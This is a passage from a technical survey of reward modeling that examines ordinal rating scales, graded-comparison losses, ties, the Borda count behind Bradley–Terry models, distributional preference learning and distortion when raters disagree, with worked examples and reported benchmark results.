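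All three rows keep the grades in the same order, so the grades alone can't show which row is right. The last row might suit a coding assistant if a 3 means the program nearly works and a 4 means it works. On a medical prompt, the widest step might instead be from 1 to 2, which separates dangerous replies from unhelpful ones, and that spacing would increase C's lead.

One can see what drives the reversal by writing the difference between the averages in terms of the steps. Let $\Delta_k$ be the worth of moving from grade $k$ to grade $k+1$. Both of C's grades lie above the first two steps, but only one of D's does. One of D's grades also lies above the third step and neither of C's does, so

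$$\text{average of C} - \text{average of D} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta_3.$$

D wins whenever the third step is worth more than the first two together. If no term had been negative, no spacing could have reversed the result. No term is negative when one reply has at least as large a share of its grades above each step as the other, as with grades of 3 and 4 against grades of 2 and 4. A developer can check this condition without knowing the spacing.

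Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, looked at articles mentioning Likert scales in three psychology journals and found that every one that analyzed ordinal data treated the grades as ordinary numbers. They show that this can lead researchers to find effects that don't exist, miss effects that do, and put two averages in the wrong order. Averaging several ordinal measurements doesn't fix the problem. They recommend the ordered probit model, which estimates the thresholds between grades from the data. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) provide a tutorial on fitting models of this kind.

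### The dispute over happiness scales

Economists have thoroughly debated the spacing between grades because much of what they know about happiness comes from questions with a few ordered answers. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, argue that such answers almost never determine which of two groups is happier on average. The ordered probit model doesn't settle the question either, unless happiness varies by exactly the same amount within both groups.

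Their argument uses the fact that stretching a scale can change an average without changing anyone's rank. Suppose happiness follows a bell curve in two groups, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 in the first, and a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.5 in the second. The first group has the higher average. Now replace each person's happiness $h$ by $e^h$, which keeps everyone in the same order but stretches the top of the scale. The mean of $e^h$ is $e^{\mu + s^2/2}$, where $\mu$ is the old mean and $s$ the old standard deviation. This gives 4.5 for the first group and 6.9 for the second, so the second group now has the higher average. Ordered answers fit both scales equally well. Bond and Lang examined nine prominent areas of happiness research, and the data in none of them met the conditions for ranking the groups without such assumptions.

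Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, reply that relabeling the grades can reverse a result only if the effect runs in different directions in different parts of the scale. One of their examples is American survey data from 1973 to 2006, with the answers "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy". As national income rose, the shares giving the lowest and the highest answer both fell, and the highest fell about twice as fast. With equal steps between the answers, average happiness fell slightly. If the lower step is worth more than 2.11 times the upper one, average happiness rose. The fall isn't statistically significant, and neither is the rise, even if the upper step is worth nothing. Bond and Lang get a significant reversal from these data by letting happiness vary with income among people who give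 the same answer, a method Kaiser and Vendrik consider speculative.

Much of the dispute is therefore about how unequal the steps are. *A Happy Probability* (2024) argues that a scale may not be exactly cardinal, yet treating it as cardinal may make no practical difference. *The Comparability of Subjective Scales* compares differences between people to measuring sticks of different lengths, and unequal steps to a bent stick, which may still be good enough if the bend is slight.

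Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, measured how unevenly people space the grades on a rating scale. They asked people in Britain and the United States to answer a life-satisfaction question on a scale from 0 to 10, and then to place a slider for each answer so that the distances matched how they had understood the scale. They divided the standard deviation of each person's steps by its largest possible value, which gives 0 for equal steps and 1 if a single step covers the whole range. The average was 0.17 among the 883 people who passed the comprehension checks. Three other methods, including one that compared people's ratings of their own height and weight with the real figures, gave averages from 0.12 to 0.24.

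On this measure, the spacing 0, 1, 2, 10 and 11 scores 0.64, far more than the average respondent's. The spacing 0, 2, 4, 8 and 11, which makes C and D equal, scores only 0.17, and no spacing closer to equal steps would eliminate C's lead. An average-sized departure from equal steps, in the least favorable direction, is therefore enough to erase a half-grade difference. People judging chatbot replies may space their grades differently from people judging their own lives.

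Kaiser and Lepinteur then reproduced 73 papers on wellbeing, with more than 28,000 estimated effects. About a quarter of these effects change direction under some plausible spacing of the grades, and about 60 percent do if any spacing is allowed. Very clear results mostly kept their direction. The relative sizes of effects were much more sensitive to spacing. For example, the amount of income that would make up for unemployment varied substantially even when the steps between grades were only mildly unequal.

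This is a problem for reward modeling because pairwise choices lack information about the relative size of the differences between replies, and grades are least reliable on that point. Grades would mostly put replies in the right order, which pairwise choices can already do.

### How many grades to offer

More grades make each interval narrower, so fewer different opinions get the same label. Jones (2021) cites older work which found that treating grades as numbers does little harm with five or more levels, but adds that recent demonstrations of serious errors have weakened the case for doing so. Kaiser and Vendrik find that people seem to space the answers less evenly on scales with only three.

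These findings concern how analysts can treat the grades, and they don't establish how many grades a rater can use consistently. If a rater would give the same reply a 6 on Monday and an 8 on Thursday, differences of that size on a ten-point scale may reflect the rater's inconsistency rather than the quality of the replies. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* points to best-worst scaling, which avoids this problem by having raters pick the best and the worst item from a small set. The survey cites evidence that the method is efficient and reliable, but raters who use it don't directly state how strong their preferences are.

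### From grades to a training loss

For single scores, the simplest method is to train the reward model to predict the grade $g$ by minimizing

$$\big(r(x,y) - g\big)^2.$$

The average grade minimizes this loss, so the reward model would give reply C a 3 and reply D a 2.5. These predictions assume, without checking, that the steps between grades are equal. Whitfill and Slocum used the same squared error for stated prices, but grades lack a common unit like the dollar.

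Graded comparisons need a different treatment because the label describes a difference between two replies. The Bradley–Terry loss is $-\log\sigma(s)$, where $s = r(x,y) - r(x,y')$ is the reward gap in favor of the reply the rater preferred. The formula is the same for every grade. Afsharrad and colleagues describe three ways developers have added the grade to it.

Meta's Llama 2 team subtracted a margin $m$ from the gap, which gives

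$$-\log \sigma(s - m).$$

One version set the margin at 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". If the current gap is 1, a pair marked "significantly better" has a loss of 2.13 and a pair marked "negligibly better" has a loss of 0.31, so training pushes more strongly to widen the gap in the first pair. However, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, even for pairs marked "negligibly better".

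The scaled loss, which the developers of NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset introduced, multiplies the whole Bradley–Terry loss by a weight:

$$-m \log \sigma(s),$$

with weights of 3, 2 and 1. A weight of 3 has the same effect as entering the pair three times. Suppose that, among pairs the reward model can't tell apart, A wins once by "significantly better" and loses three times by "slightly better". The weights on each side add up to 3, so the fitted gap is 0, whereas the unweighted loss would put A behind by 1.10. The developer has in effect decided that one significant improvement is worth three slight ones, and the raters never said so.

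Soft labels turn each grade into a probability $p$ and use

$$-p \log \sigma(s) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-s).$$

This loss is lowest when $\sigma(s) = p$, so example values of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 for the four grades give gaps of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. Unlike the first two methods, soft labels stop a weak preference from producing a huge gap. But they treat the strength of a preference as if it were the level of agreement among raters. Nearly everyone would prefer a correctly spelled reply to a misspelled one, so the probability of preferring it should be about 0.99, but most raters would call it only slightly better, which gives 0.75.

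### Learning the thresholds

All three methods need numbers that somebody has to choose. Ordinal regression instead applies the threshold model to the reward gap and learns the thresholds from the data. On a seven-point scale from −3 to 3, with 0 for "about equal", the probability of a label of at least $k$ in favor of the first reply is

$$P(z \ge k) = \sigma(s - \zeta_k), \qquad k = 1, 2, 3.$$

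The symmetric version uses the same thresholds with a minus sign for labels that favor the other reply. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the rater's label.

Suppose training has arrived at thresholds of 0.5, 1.5 and 3. A pair with a reward gap of 1 then has these chances:

| Label | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 2% | 6% | 11% | 20% | 24% | 26% | 12% |

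If the rater enters a 1, the loss is lowest, at 1.41, when the reward model's gap is 1, midway between the thresholds at 0.5 and 1.5. If the gap were 5, the loss would be 4.00, and training would narrow the gap. All differences beyond the last threshold get a label of 3. That label has no upper threshold, so the gap for such a pair can keep growing.

Afsharrad and colleagues also test an all-threshold loss. It sums a penalty for every threshold, and each penalty is large when the gap is on the wrong side of that threshold. A prediction three grades off therefore gets a larger total penalty than a prediction one grade off. The loss doesn't need a probability model of how raters choose grades.

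Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if the reward model already places every training pair in the right interval, multiplying all rewards and thresholds by the same number above 1 always lowers the loss. Training would therefore keep scaling both up without limit. They prevent this by adding a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared thresholds, which also limits the size of the rewards.

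Graded comparisons partly avoid Whitfill and Slocum's impossibility theorem. The proof uses two developers who agree on which reply is better for each prompt but disagree on whether a medical warning or a spelling correction matters more. With grades, one would mark the warning "significantly better" and the spelling "slightly better", and the other would do the reverse, so an algorithm could tell them apart. But the same proof works with larger numbers. If one developer values two improvements at 100 and 50, the other values them at 50 and 100, and all four values earn the top grade, the developers' labels are identical. Adding grades therefore reduces the range of mistakes but doesn't eliminate it.

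This gain also depends on raters using one set of thresholds for all prompts. A rater who takes "significantly better" to mean "significantly better, as cover letters go" uses a different scale for each kind of prompt, so the grades can't be compared across kinds. Learning the thresholds doesn't establish the spacing between grades either, because the learned distances depend on the assumption that raters' errors follow a logistic curve of constant width. Kaiser and Lepinteur note that concerns very similar to those about averages apply to ordered logit and probit models.

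### Ties and discarded grades

The standard Bradley–Terry loss doesn't handle "about equal" labels, so developers who use it usually drop tied pairs, even though ties can be very informative. Suppose two replies about chest pain both tell the user to call an ambulance, one bluntly and the other kindly, and the rater marks them as equal. That label is evidence that the advice matters and the bluntness doesn't. A reward model can't learn this from a single comparison between a blunt reply that gives the advice and a kind reply that omits it. The label is still coarse, because Afsharrad and colleagues define the middle grade to include both raters who see no real difference and raters who are unsure.

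Dropping ties also distorts the gaps a developer estimates from choice frequencies. Under the example thresholds above, a pair with a true gap of 1 gets a label favoring A 62 percent of the time and B 18 percent of the time. If the developer drops the ties and applies the Bradley–Terry formula, the estimated gap is $\log(0.62/0.18)$, or about 1.23.

Throwing away weak preferences, as the Llama 3 team did, makes this worse. If a developer merged the top two grades here and kept only labels of 2 or 3 in either direction, a true gap of 1 would appear as 1.60 and a true gap of 3 as 4.31. The second gap is three times the first but would look only 2.7 times as large. The team may still have had good reasons, since weak preferences are more often wrong about which reply is better.

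Statisticians have had a model with ties since 1967. The Rao–Kupper model adds a number $\lambda \ge 1$ to the Bradley–Terry formula, so that the chance of preferring A is

$$\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + \lambda e^{r_B}}.$$

This equals $\sigma(r_A - r_B - \log\lambda)$, so the model is ordinal regression with three grades and thresholds at $\pm\log\lambda$. Liu and colleagues object that $\lambda$ needs tuning and that a five-grade version would need two more parameters. Learning the thresholds from data largely answers this objection.

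### Grades as estimates of agreement

In 2024, Liu and colleagues made an early attempt at a theory of graded comparisons. They code each label as a number $Z$ from 0 to 1 and use it as a soft label, for example 1 for "better", 0.5 for "same" and 0 for "worse". They assume only that raters' labels for a pair average out to the share of the population that prefers the first reply. They call this the wisdom of the crowd, after Francis Galton's report of a contest in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess was off by one pound.

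Suppose 80 percent of people prefer A. If raters can enter only 0 or 1, they enter 1 80 percent of the time, and the variance of the label is 0.16. If they can also enter 0.5, they might enter 1 60 percent of the time and 0.5 the other 40 percent. The average is still 0.8, but the variance falls to 0.06. Liu and colleagues prove in general that finer labels of this kind never increase the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a model can fit random noise. They can therefore tighten the guarantee on how well the model will do on new data.

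They also prove that, averaged over all possible data, the loss is the same for two grades as for five. With unlimited data, a developer would therefore get the same reward model from either. In this theory, finer grades only reduce noise, because both kinds of label estimate the same choice frequency. The spelling correction that 99 percent of people prefer would still look as valuable as the medical correction.

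The proposed instructions would tell raters that "slightly better" means 75 percent of the population would prefer the reply. This gives the grade a definite numerical meaning, which most rating scales lack, but raters would have to guess how many other people would prefer the reply instead of reporting how much the difference matters.

In the experiments, a large reward model stood in for the raters. Liu and colleagues used its scores to compute a preference probability for each pair and drew labels that satisfied the assumption exactly. They then trained two small language models as reward models and tested them on RewardBench, which checks how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. The results are averages over five runs:

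| Training labels | Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Two grades | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three grades | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five grades | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the improvement came from adding the tie. On new pairs from the training dataset, the differences were under one percentage point. The simulated raters all used the same thresholds and had no misunderstandings, so finer grades would probably help less with real raters.

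A second experiment kept the number of training pairs at 32,768 and varied the share of ties. With 25 percent ties, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 76.6 to 76.7 percent for Llama and from 83.2 to 84.9 percent for Gemma. With 50 percent, it was slightly lower than without ties for both. The predicted probabilities improved far more. At 25 percent ties, their cross-entropy, which measures the mismatch with the labeling model's probabilities, fell from 1.04 to 0.33 for Llama and from 6.48 to 0.60 for Gemma. The reward models trained without ties were far too confident. Ties therefore improved the models' estimates of the gaps between replies much more than their ordering of the replies. When trained only on ties, both models learned to predict an even chance for every pair.

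### Learned thresholds on human grades

Afsharrad and colleagues tested ordinal regression on human labels from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, which both grade comparisons on a seven-point scale. They trained reward models from three language models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B, and compared three versions of ordinal regression with the margin, scaled and soft-label losses. They scored each reward model on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, a similar test. Two datasets, three language models and two benchmarks make 12 configurations:

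| Loss | Mean of the 12 average scores | Configurations with the best average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal regression, symmetric | 71.1% | 7 |
| Scaled | 69.4% | 2 |
| Margin | 69.1% | 1 |
| All-threshold | 68.0% | 1 |
| Ordinal regression, asymmetric | 67.6% | 0 |
| Soft labels | 66.8% | 1 |

The symmetric method is the best overall, but its lead is modest and inconsistent. With Zephyr on HelpSteer2, it scored 76.8 percent on RewardBench, while soft labels scored 80.7 percent. With Mistral, an older method did best in three out of four cases.

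The asymmetric method's results are a reason to be cautious about all of these numbers. It differs from the symmetric method only in learning six thresholds instead of three, but it scored up to 7.9 percentage points lower. Three extra thresholds are unlikely to make a model with seven billion parameters overfit that badly. Unstable training seems a better explanation. Afsharrad and colleagues used a single random seed, so we can't tell from the tables whether a higher score came from a better loss or a luckier run.

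They also tested whether the reward model could predict the grade itself. On HelpSteer3 validation data, the symmetric method got the exact grade about 55 percent of the time and came within one grade 85 percent of the time. On the HelpSteer2 test set of 448 examples, the figures were 29.7 and 72.5 percent. The difference may come partly from the datasets. Overfitting also contributes, because the HelpSteer2 model got 60.2 percent of its training examples exactly right, about twice its rate on new ones. Random guessing among the seven grades would be right 14 percent of the time.

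The older losses did much worse on this test. Afsharrad and colleagues fitted thresholds to the fixed rewards of models already trained with those losses. The best of these models got 16.1 percent of the HelpSteer2 test grades exactly right, hardly more than random guessing. This is the strongest evidence in the paper that learning the thresholds during training captures some information about strength that the other methods miss.

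### Comparing the size of errors

On RewardBench, a Llama model trained with the plain Bradley–Terry loss ranked 433 pairs in the wrong order, compared with 282 for the symmetric method. Among the misranked pairs, the average reward gap in favor of the worse reply fell from 3.83 to 0.50. Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that the ordinal model is wrong mainly on close cases and with low confidence.

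Rescaling the rewards changes the size of the errors but not their number. Dividing every reward in the Bradley–Terry model by 10 would leave its ranking and its 433 errors unchanged, but would reduce their average size to 0.38, less than the ordinal model's. Both models do express a reward gap in units of the same logistic noise, so a gap of 20 in a Bradley–Terry model amounts to near certainty, and near certainty about a wrong answer is a fault. But the ordinal model had a penalty that holds down its thresholds and, as the paper shows, its rewards. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of using grades with the effect of the penalty, and a similar penalty on the Bradley–Terry rewards might have produced much of the same reduction in error size.

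A fairer comparison would divide each model's errors by its typical gap on pairs it ranks correctly, or rescale both models on held-out data before comparing their probabilities. When training the policy, a developer can cancel a difference in scale by adjusting the penalty for drifting from the starting model, but this adjustment cannot fix a model whose worst errors are large compared with its correct judgments.

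### Noise in the grades

Afsharrad and colleagues deliberately corrupted the training labels, using the symmetric method with Llama on HelpSteer2. When they replaced a quarter of the labels with random ones, the RewardBench score fell from 84.3 to 80.4 percent, and with half of them random it fell to 75.7. They also moved labels one grade up or down with equal probability. The score was 80.8 percent with three quarters of the labels moved and 84.6 with all of them moved, slightly higher than with clean data. More noise shouldn't help, so this difference of almost four points suggests roughly how much scores vary between runs.

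Moving a label by one grade can turn "slightly better" into a tie, but it never reverses which reply is preferred. The test therefore adds noise to the strength of the labels and mostly preserves their direction. The scores hardly changed, which suggests that RewardBench is a poor measure of whether a reward model has learned how strong a preference is, since it checks only the order of two replies.

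Afsharrad and colleagues describe these moves as systematic errors of calibration, which learned thresholds can correct. But moves in random directions cancel out on average. A rater who calls every small difference "significantly better" always errs toward exaggeration, and thresholds shared by all raters can't correct her labels without distorting those of more cautious raters.

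## Merging raters who disagree

Raters with different thresholds may still agree on which reply is better. When they disagree, a developer who trains one reward model has to turn conflicting labels into a single score. Suppose a user asks why their internet connection keeps dropping. Reply A is a terse list of router settings, and reply B explains the same settings in plain words. Most raters are technical, and they find A perfect and B a little slow. The others can't follow A at all.

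| Raters | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 1.0 | 0.9 | A |
| 40 percent | 0 | 1.0 | B |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.94 | |

If every rater picks the reply they value more, A wins 60 percent of the choices and the Bradley–Terry model puts it ahead by $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. A policy trained on this reward will write more replies like A, even though the technical raters would lose only 0.1 by getting B and the others lose everything by getting A. Pairwise choices don't record how strongly each rater prefers a reply, and here that omission determines which group gets the reply it prefers.

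### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat this as a case of hidden context. A reply $a$ has a value $u(a,z)$, where $z$ is whatever affects the judgment but is missing from the reward model's input. In the router example, $z$ is the rater's technical knowledge. It could also be the instructions a rater received, the day of the week, or a lapse of attention. The data contain only $p(a,b)$, the share of comparisons in which raters choose $a$ over $b$, across all values of $z$.

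Their example is a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they want information about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Most customers come from high-income families and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns not to mention the grant. This is slightly better for the majority and much worse for students who can't afford college without the grant.

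### Reward models and the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks replies by their Borda count, a score from an eighteenth-century voting rule. For a set of $n$ replies, the Borda count is a reply's average win rate:

$$\text{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b} p(a,b),$$

where a reply counts as winning half of its comparisons with itself. The result assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a separate reward for each reply.

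The proof takes the derivative of the Bradley–Terry loss with respect to one reply's reward and sets it to zero. This gives

$$\sum_b \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_b p(a,b).$$

The left side is the number of wins the reward model predicts for $a$ against the whole set, and the right side is the number $a$ actually gets. Training therefore adjusts each reward until the two totals match. Since the predicted total rises with the reward, the reply with more wins must have the higher reward. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equation to Zermelo; Bradley and Terry later rediscovered it independently.

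With only two replies, the Borda count simply follows the majority. With three it can go against both the majority and the average, as in this case from Siththaranjan and colleagues:

| Raters | Reply a | Reply b | Reply c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30 percent | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 percent | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average value | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Reply a has the highest average and beats each of the others with 60 percent of the choices. Reply b loses to a but beats c with 90 percent, so it is chosen most often overall. Solving the equations with c's reward set to 0 gives rewards of about 1.03 for a and 1.17 for b. The fitted model predicts that 46 percent of raters will choose a over b, but 60 percent do. The ranking of Xing's three replies, which put the middle one first, was wrong for the same reason, although those raters differed in attention,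 not taste.

The Borda count also depends on which other replies are in the data. If we add to the router example a reply B′, a wordier copy of B that every rater considers slightly worse than B, reply A still wins 60 percent of its comparisons. Reply B wins 40 percent of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with B′, an average of 70 percent, so B now gets the higher reward even though no rater has changed their mind about A or B. A wordier copy of A would have increased A's lead. Halpern and colleagues consider this sensitivity especially troublesome for language models, because these models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and how many end up in the dataset depends largely on chance in sampling.

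Raters can also exploit the rule by misreporting their preferences. In the three-reply example, the 60 percent who love reply a could falsely report that c is better than b. That would cut b's win rate against c from 90 to 30 percent and put a in first place. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that give raters no reason to lie. Its main example is random dictatorship, which follows the preferences of one randomly chosen person.

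### What regression recovers

If raters could report values directly, the squared-error loss used for grades would recover the averages, 0.60 for A and 0.94 for B. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for any hidden context.

The Borda count equals a reply's average percentile across the raters' individual rankings. A reply that one rater finds useless may have the same percentile as one that another rater finds only marginally worse than the best. Regression averages the values themselves, so it keeps the difference between a loss of 0.1 and a loss of 1.

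Even coarse grades might be enough for the router example. Suppose the technical raters give A a 5 and B a 4, while the others give A a 1 and B a 5. The averages are 3.4 for A and 4.4 for B. Unequal spacing between grades would reverse this order only if the step from 4 to 5 were worth more than twice the three lower steps combined. When a disagreement is this lopsided, discarding the grades does far more harm than being unsure of their spacing.

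Regression gives more influence to people with extreme values. That helps the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. Raters can also gain influence by exaggerating. And the average has a clear meaning only if 1.0 represents the same benefit to everyone, which neither grades nor dollar amounts establish.

Pairwise choices give a Borda order that matches the order by average value if the differences between raters amount to independent noise with the same distribution for every reply. This reasonably describes careless clicking, but not raters who can't follow A, because their difficulty is specific to that reply.

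A better algorithm cannot remove the problem in general. Suppose everyone values reply A at 0, while half of the raters value reply B at 3 and the other half value it at −1. In a second population, the two halves value B at 1 and −3. B's average value is 1 in the first population and −1 in the second, but raters split evenly between A and B in both. Whitfill and Slocum's impossibility theorem needed two prompts to create such an ambiguity for a single developer, whereas one prompt is enough when raters disagree.

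*The Sign Estimator* (2025) avoids this result by assuming that the difference in value between two replies varies symmetrically around its average across raters. The majority then prefers whichever reply has the higher average, so the method can recover the order of the averages without identifying the types of rater. The router example is far from symmetric, since most raters favor A by 0.1 and the rest favor B by 1.

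### Reward models that predict a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each reply a range of values instead of one number. In one version the model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the loss when a rater prefers $a$ to $b$ is

$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right),$$

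where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second version outputs probabilities for ten evenly spaced values. A reply gets a large spread if its comparisons stay close to even against both much better and much worse replies.

The method can detect disagreement but doesn't recover the average. Reply A gets 60 percent of the choices, so the fraction inside $\Phi$ is about 0.25. The difference in means could be 0.25 with a combined spread of 1, or 2.5 with a spread of 10. Reply A has the higher mean in both cases.

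The main test used HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which some raters chose the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. A reward model trained on both kinds of label gets no information about which criterion each rater used. Siththaranjan and colleagues measured how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. They also measured how well each model predicted the helpfulness labels on ordinary prompts.

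| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, scored cautiously | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten values, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, scored cautiously | 13.4% | 66.2% |

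Cautious scoring uses the 1st percentile of the predicted scores instead of the mean. A detailed answer to a harmful request does well on helpfulness and badly on harmlessness, so its predicted scores vary widely and their 1st percentile is low. The benefit comes entirely from using the 1st percentile, since both distributional models did worse than the standard one when they used the mean.

The models also estimated how much of the variation in value came from the replies rather than from hidden context. In the mean-and-spread version, this share was 0.89 for helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 for the mixture. The lower share for the mixture shows that the method detected hidden context without identifying it.

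These effects are probably larger than they would be with the original dataset, where most harmlessness labels came from prompts meant to provoke harmful behavior. A reward model could therefore predict from the prompt which objective the rater had used. To remove that clue, Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data for the opposite objective. GPT-3.5 agreed with the human raters only 63 percent of the time when it used the same objective as they did. The experiment also scored fixed pairs of answers and didn't train a chatbot. A developer who records which instructions each rater followed can avoid this problem more easily by training two reward models and deciding how to combine them.

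### Distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much average utility a training method can lose when users disagree. They take the best average utility any permitted policy could achieve and divide it by the average utility of the policy the method produces. The method's distortion is this ratio for the population of users that makes it largest. A distortion of 1 means the method loses nothing. In the router example, always giving reply A produces a ratio of 0.94 to 0.60, or 1.57.

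The analysis assumes that each user assigns every reply a utility between 0 and 1 and makes noisy choices. User $i$ prefers A to B with probability

$$\sigma\big(\beta\,(u_i(A) - u_i(B))\big),$$

where $\beta$ is the same for everyone and measures how reliably people choose the reply they value more. The data are unlimited, and each prompt is treated separately, with a free reward for every reply. The bounds use the quantity

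$$D = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

| Method | Distortion with no limit on drift | Distortion with a limit on drift |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | At least $D$ | At least $D$ |
| Nash learning | $D$ | $D$ |
| RLHF and DPO | At most $D^2$, and at least about $\beta$ when $\beta$ is large | Can grow exponentially with $\beta$ |

Nash learning from human feedback, the best of the alternatives, searches for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat on average in head-to-head choices, without reducing those choices to a reward. If raters usually prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, all by the same margin, the policy gives each response a third of the time.

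If a user picks a worthless reply over a perfect one 1 percent of the time, $\beta$ is 4.60 and $D$ is about 2.34. Nash learning then guarantees at least 43 percent of the best possible average utility, while RLHF without a drift limit guarantees only 18 percent.

To see why some loss is unavoidable, suppose 2.3 percent of users value one special reply at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values the special reply at 0 and all others at 0.01. At this $\beta$, the minority's strong preferences exactly offset the majority's weak ones, so every comparison splits evenly. The special reply has 2.34 times the average utility of any other, but it can't be identified from the data. This worst case is rather artificial, since almost all users get little or nothing from any reply and the difference in average utility is only about 0.013.

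These guarantees depend on the noise in people's choices. With $\beta$ at 4.60, the technical raters would choose A over B only 61 percent of the time, because they barely care, while the others would choose B 99 percent of the time. A would lose, with 37 percent of all choices. For A to win a majority, $\beta$ would have to exceed about 16, where $D$ is 8. The guarantee is therefore strong only when choice frequencies reflect how much people care. Using one $\beta$ for all comparisons is also as doubtful as using a single noise level in the Bradley–Terry model.

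The exponential result for RLHF depends on a mismatch between the training data and the starting model. Gölz and colleagues construct a case in which nearly all comparisons involve a reply c that most users love but the starting model almost never writes. The drift limit keeps the policy from moving to c, which leaves only a and b. Most users get a little value from a and none from b, while a tiny minority loves b. That minority makes b win slightly more often against c than a does, so b gets the higher reward even though a has far higher average utility.

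Oko, Ulichney, Haghtalab and colleagues show in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that RLHF does much better without the mismatch than this case suggests. If the compared replies come from the starting model and the developer caps the rewards, distortion grows only in proportion to $\beta$, which is the best possible rate up to a constant. With a mismatch, distortion also grows with the logarithm of how far the two sources differ. This is a good reason for developers to collect comparisons of their own model's outputs instead of reusing comparisons of other models' replies.

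### Disagreement in two datasets

How much the theory matters depends on how often raters disagree for good reasons. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets with several judgments per pair: MultiPref, with four raters for each of about 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2, with three to five raters for each of about 12,000. It counted a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which reply was better and not all of their preferences were slight. By this definition, 39 percent of pairs diverged in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2. In 11 percent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each reply had at least one rater who considered it significantly better.

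Three of the paper's authors then assigned causes to 50 diverging pairs from each dataset. A pair could have several causes, and these were among the most common:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
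| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |

In MultiPref, another 20 percent involved two different ways of refusing a request. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects personal preferences rather than rater error. This is plausible, but they inferred the causes from the replies without asking the raters. Two replies nearly always differ in length, so it would help to know how often the same people would have named length as a factor in pairs on which raters agreed.

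They next trained reward models on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested each on 500 new pairs. One model learned to predict HelpSteer2's grades from 1 to 5, using labels merged by majority vote. Its average gap between the two replies was as follows:

| Pairs | Average reward gap |
|---|---|
| Raters agree on the better reply | 1.57 |
| Raters diverge, with strong preferences on both sides | 1.34 |
| All diverging pairs | 1.22 |
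| Most raters call it a tie | 0.86 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the gaps on diverging pairs as similar to those on agreed pairs. This is too strong for diverging pairs as a whole, because their figure of 1.22 is about midway between the figures for agreement and for ties. The description fits better when raters on both sides felt strongly, which is also when a confident score does the most damage.

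Zhang and colleagues tested more directly whether small gaps can identify divided pairs. They measured this by AUROC, the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen divided pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen other pair. The standard reward models they trained scored between 0.44 and 0.49, while guessing scores 0.5, so these models' gaps did not help identify divided pairs.

Distributional models were better at detecting disagreement. One predicts a mean and a spread for each reply, as Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed, but learns from all the labels on a pair, including ties and the difference between slight and significant preferences. Its AUROC on MultiPref was 0.615. Another predicts how many raters will give each grade from 1 to 5 and flags replies likely to get both 1s and 5s. Its AUROC on HelpSteer2 was 0.648. Each result is about 0.16 above the best standard model trained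 on the same dataset, and accuracy in picking the preferred reply hardly changed. Even with an AUROC of 0.65, a model comparing an example that divided raters with one that didn't would still rank them in the wrong order about a third of the time.

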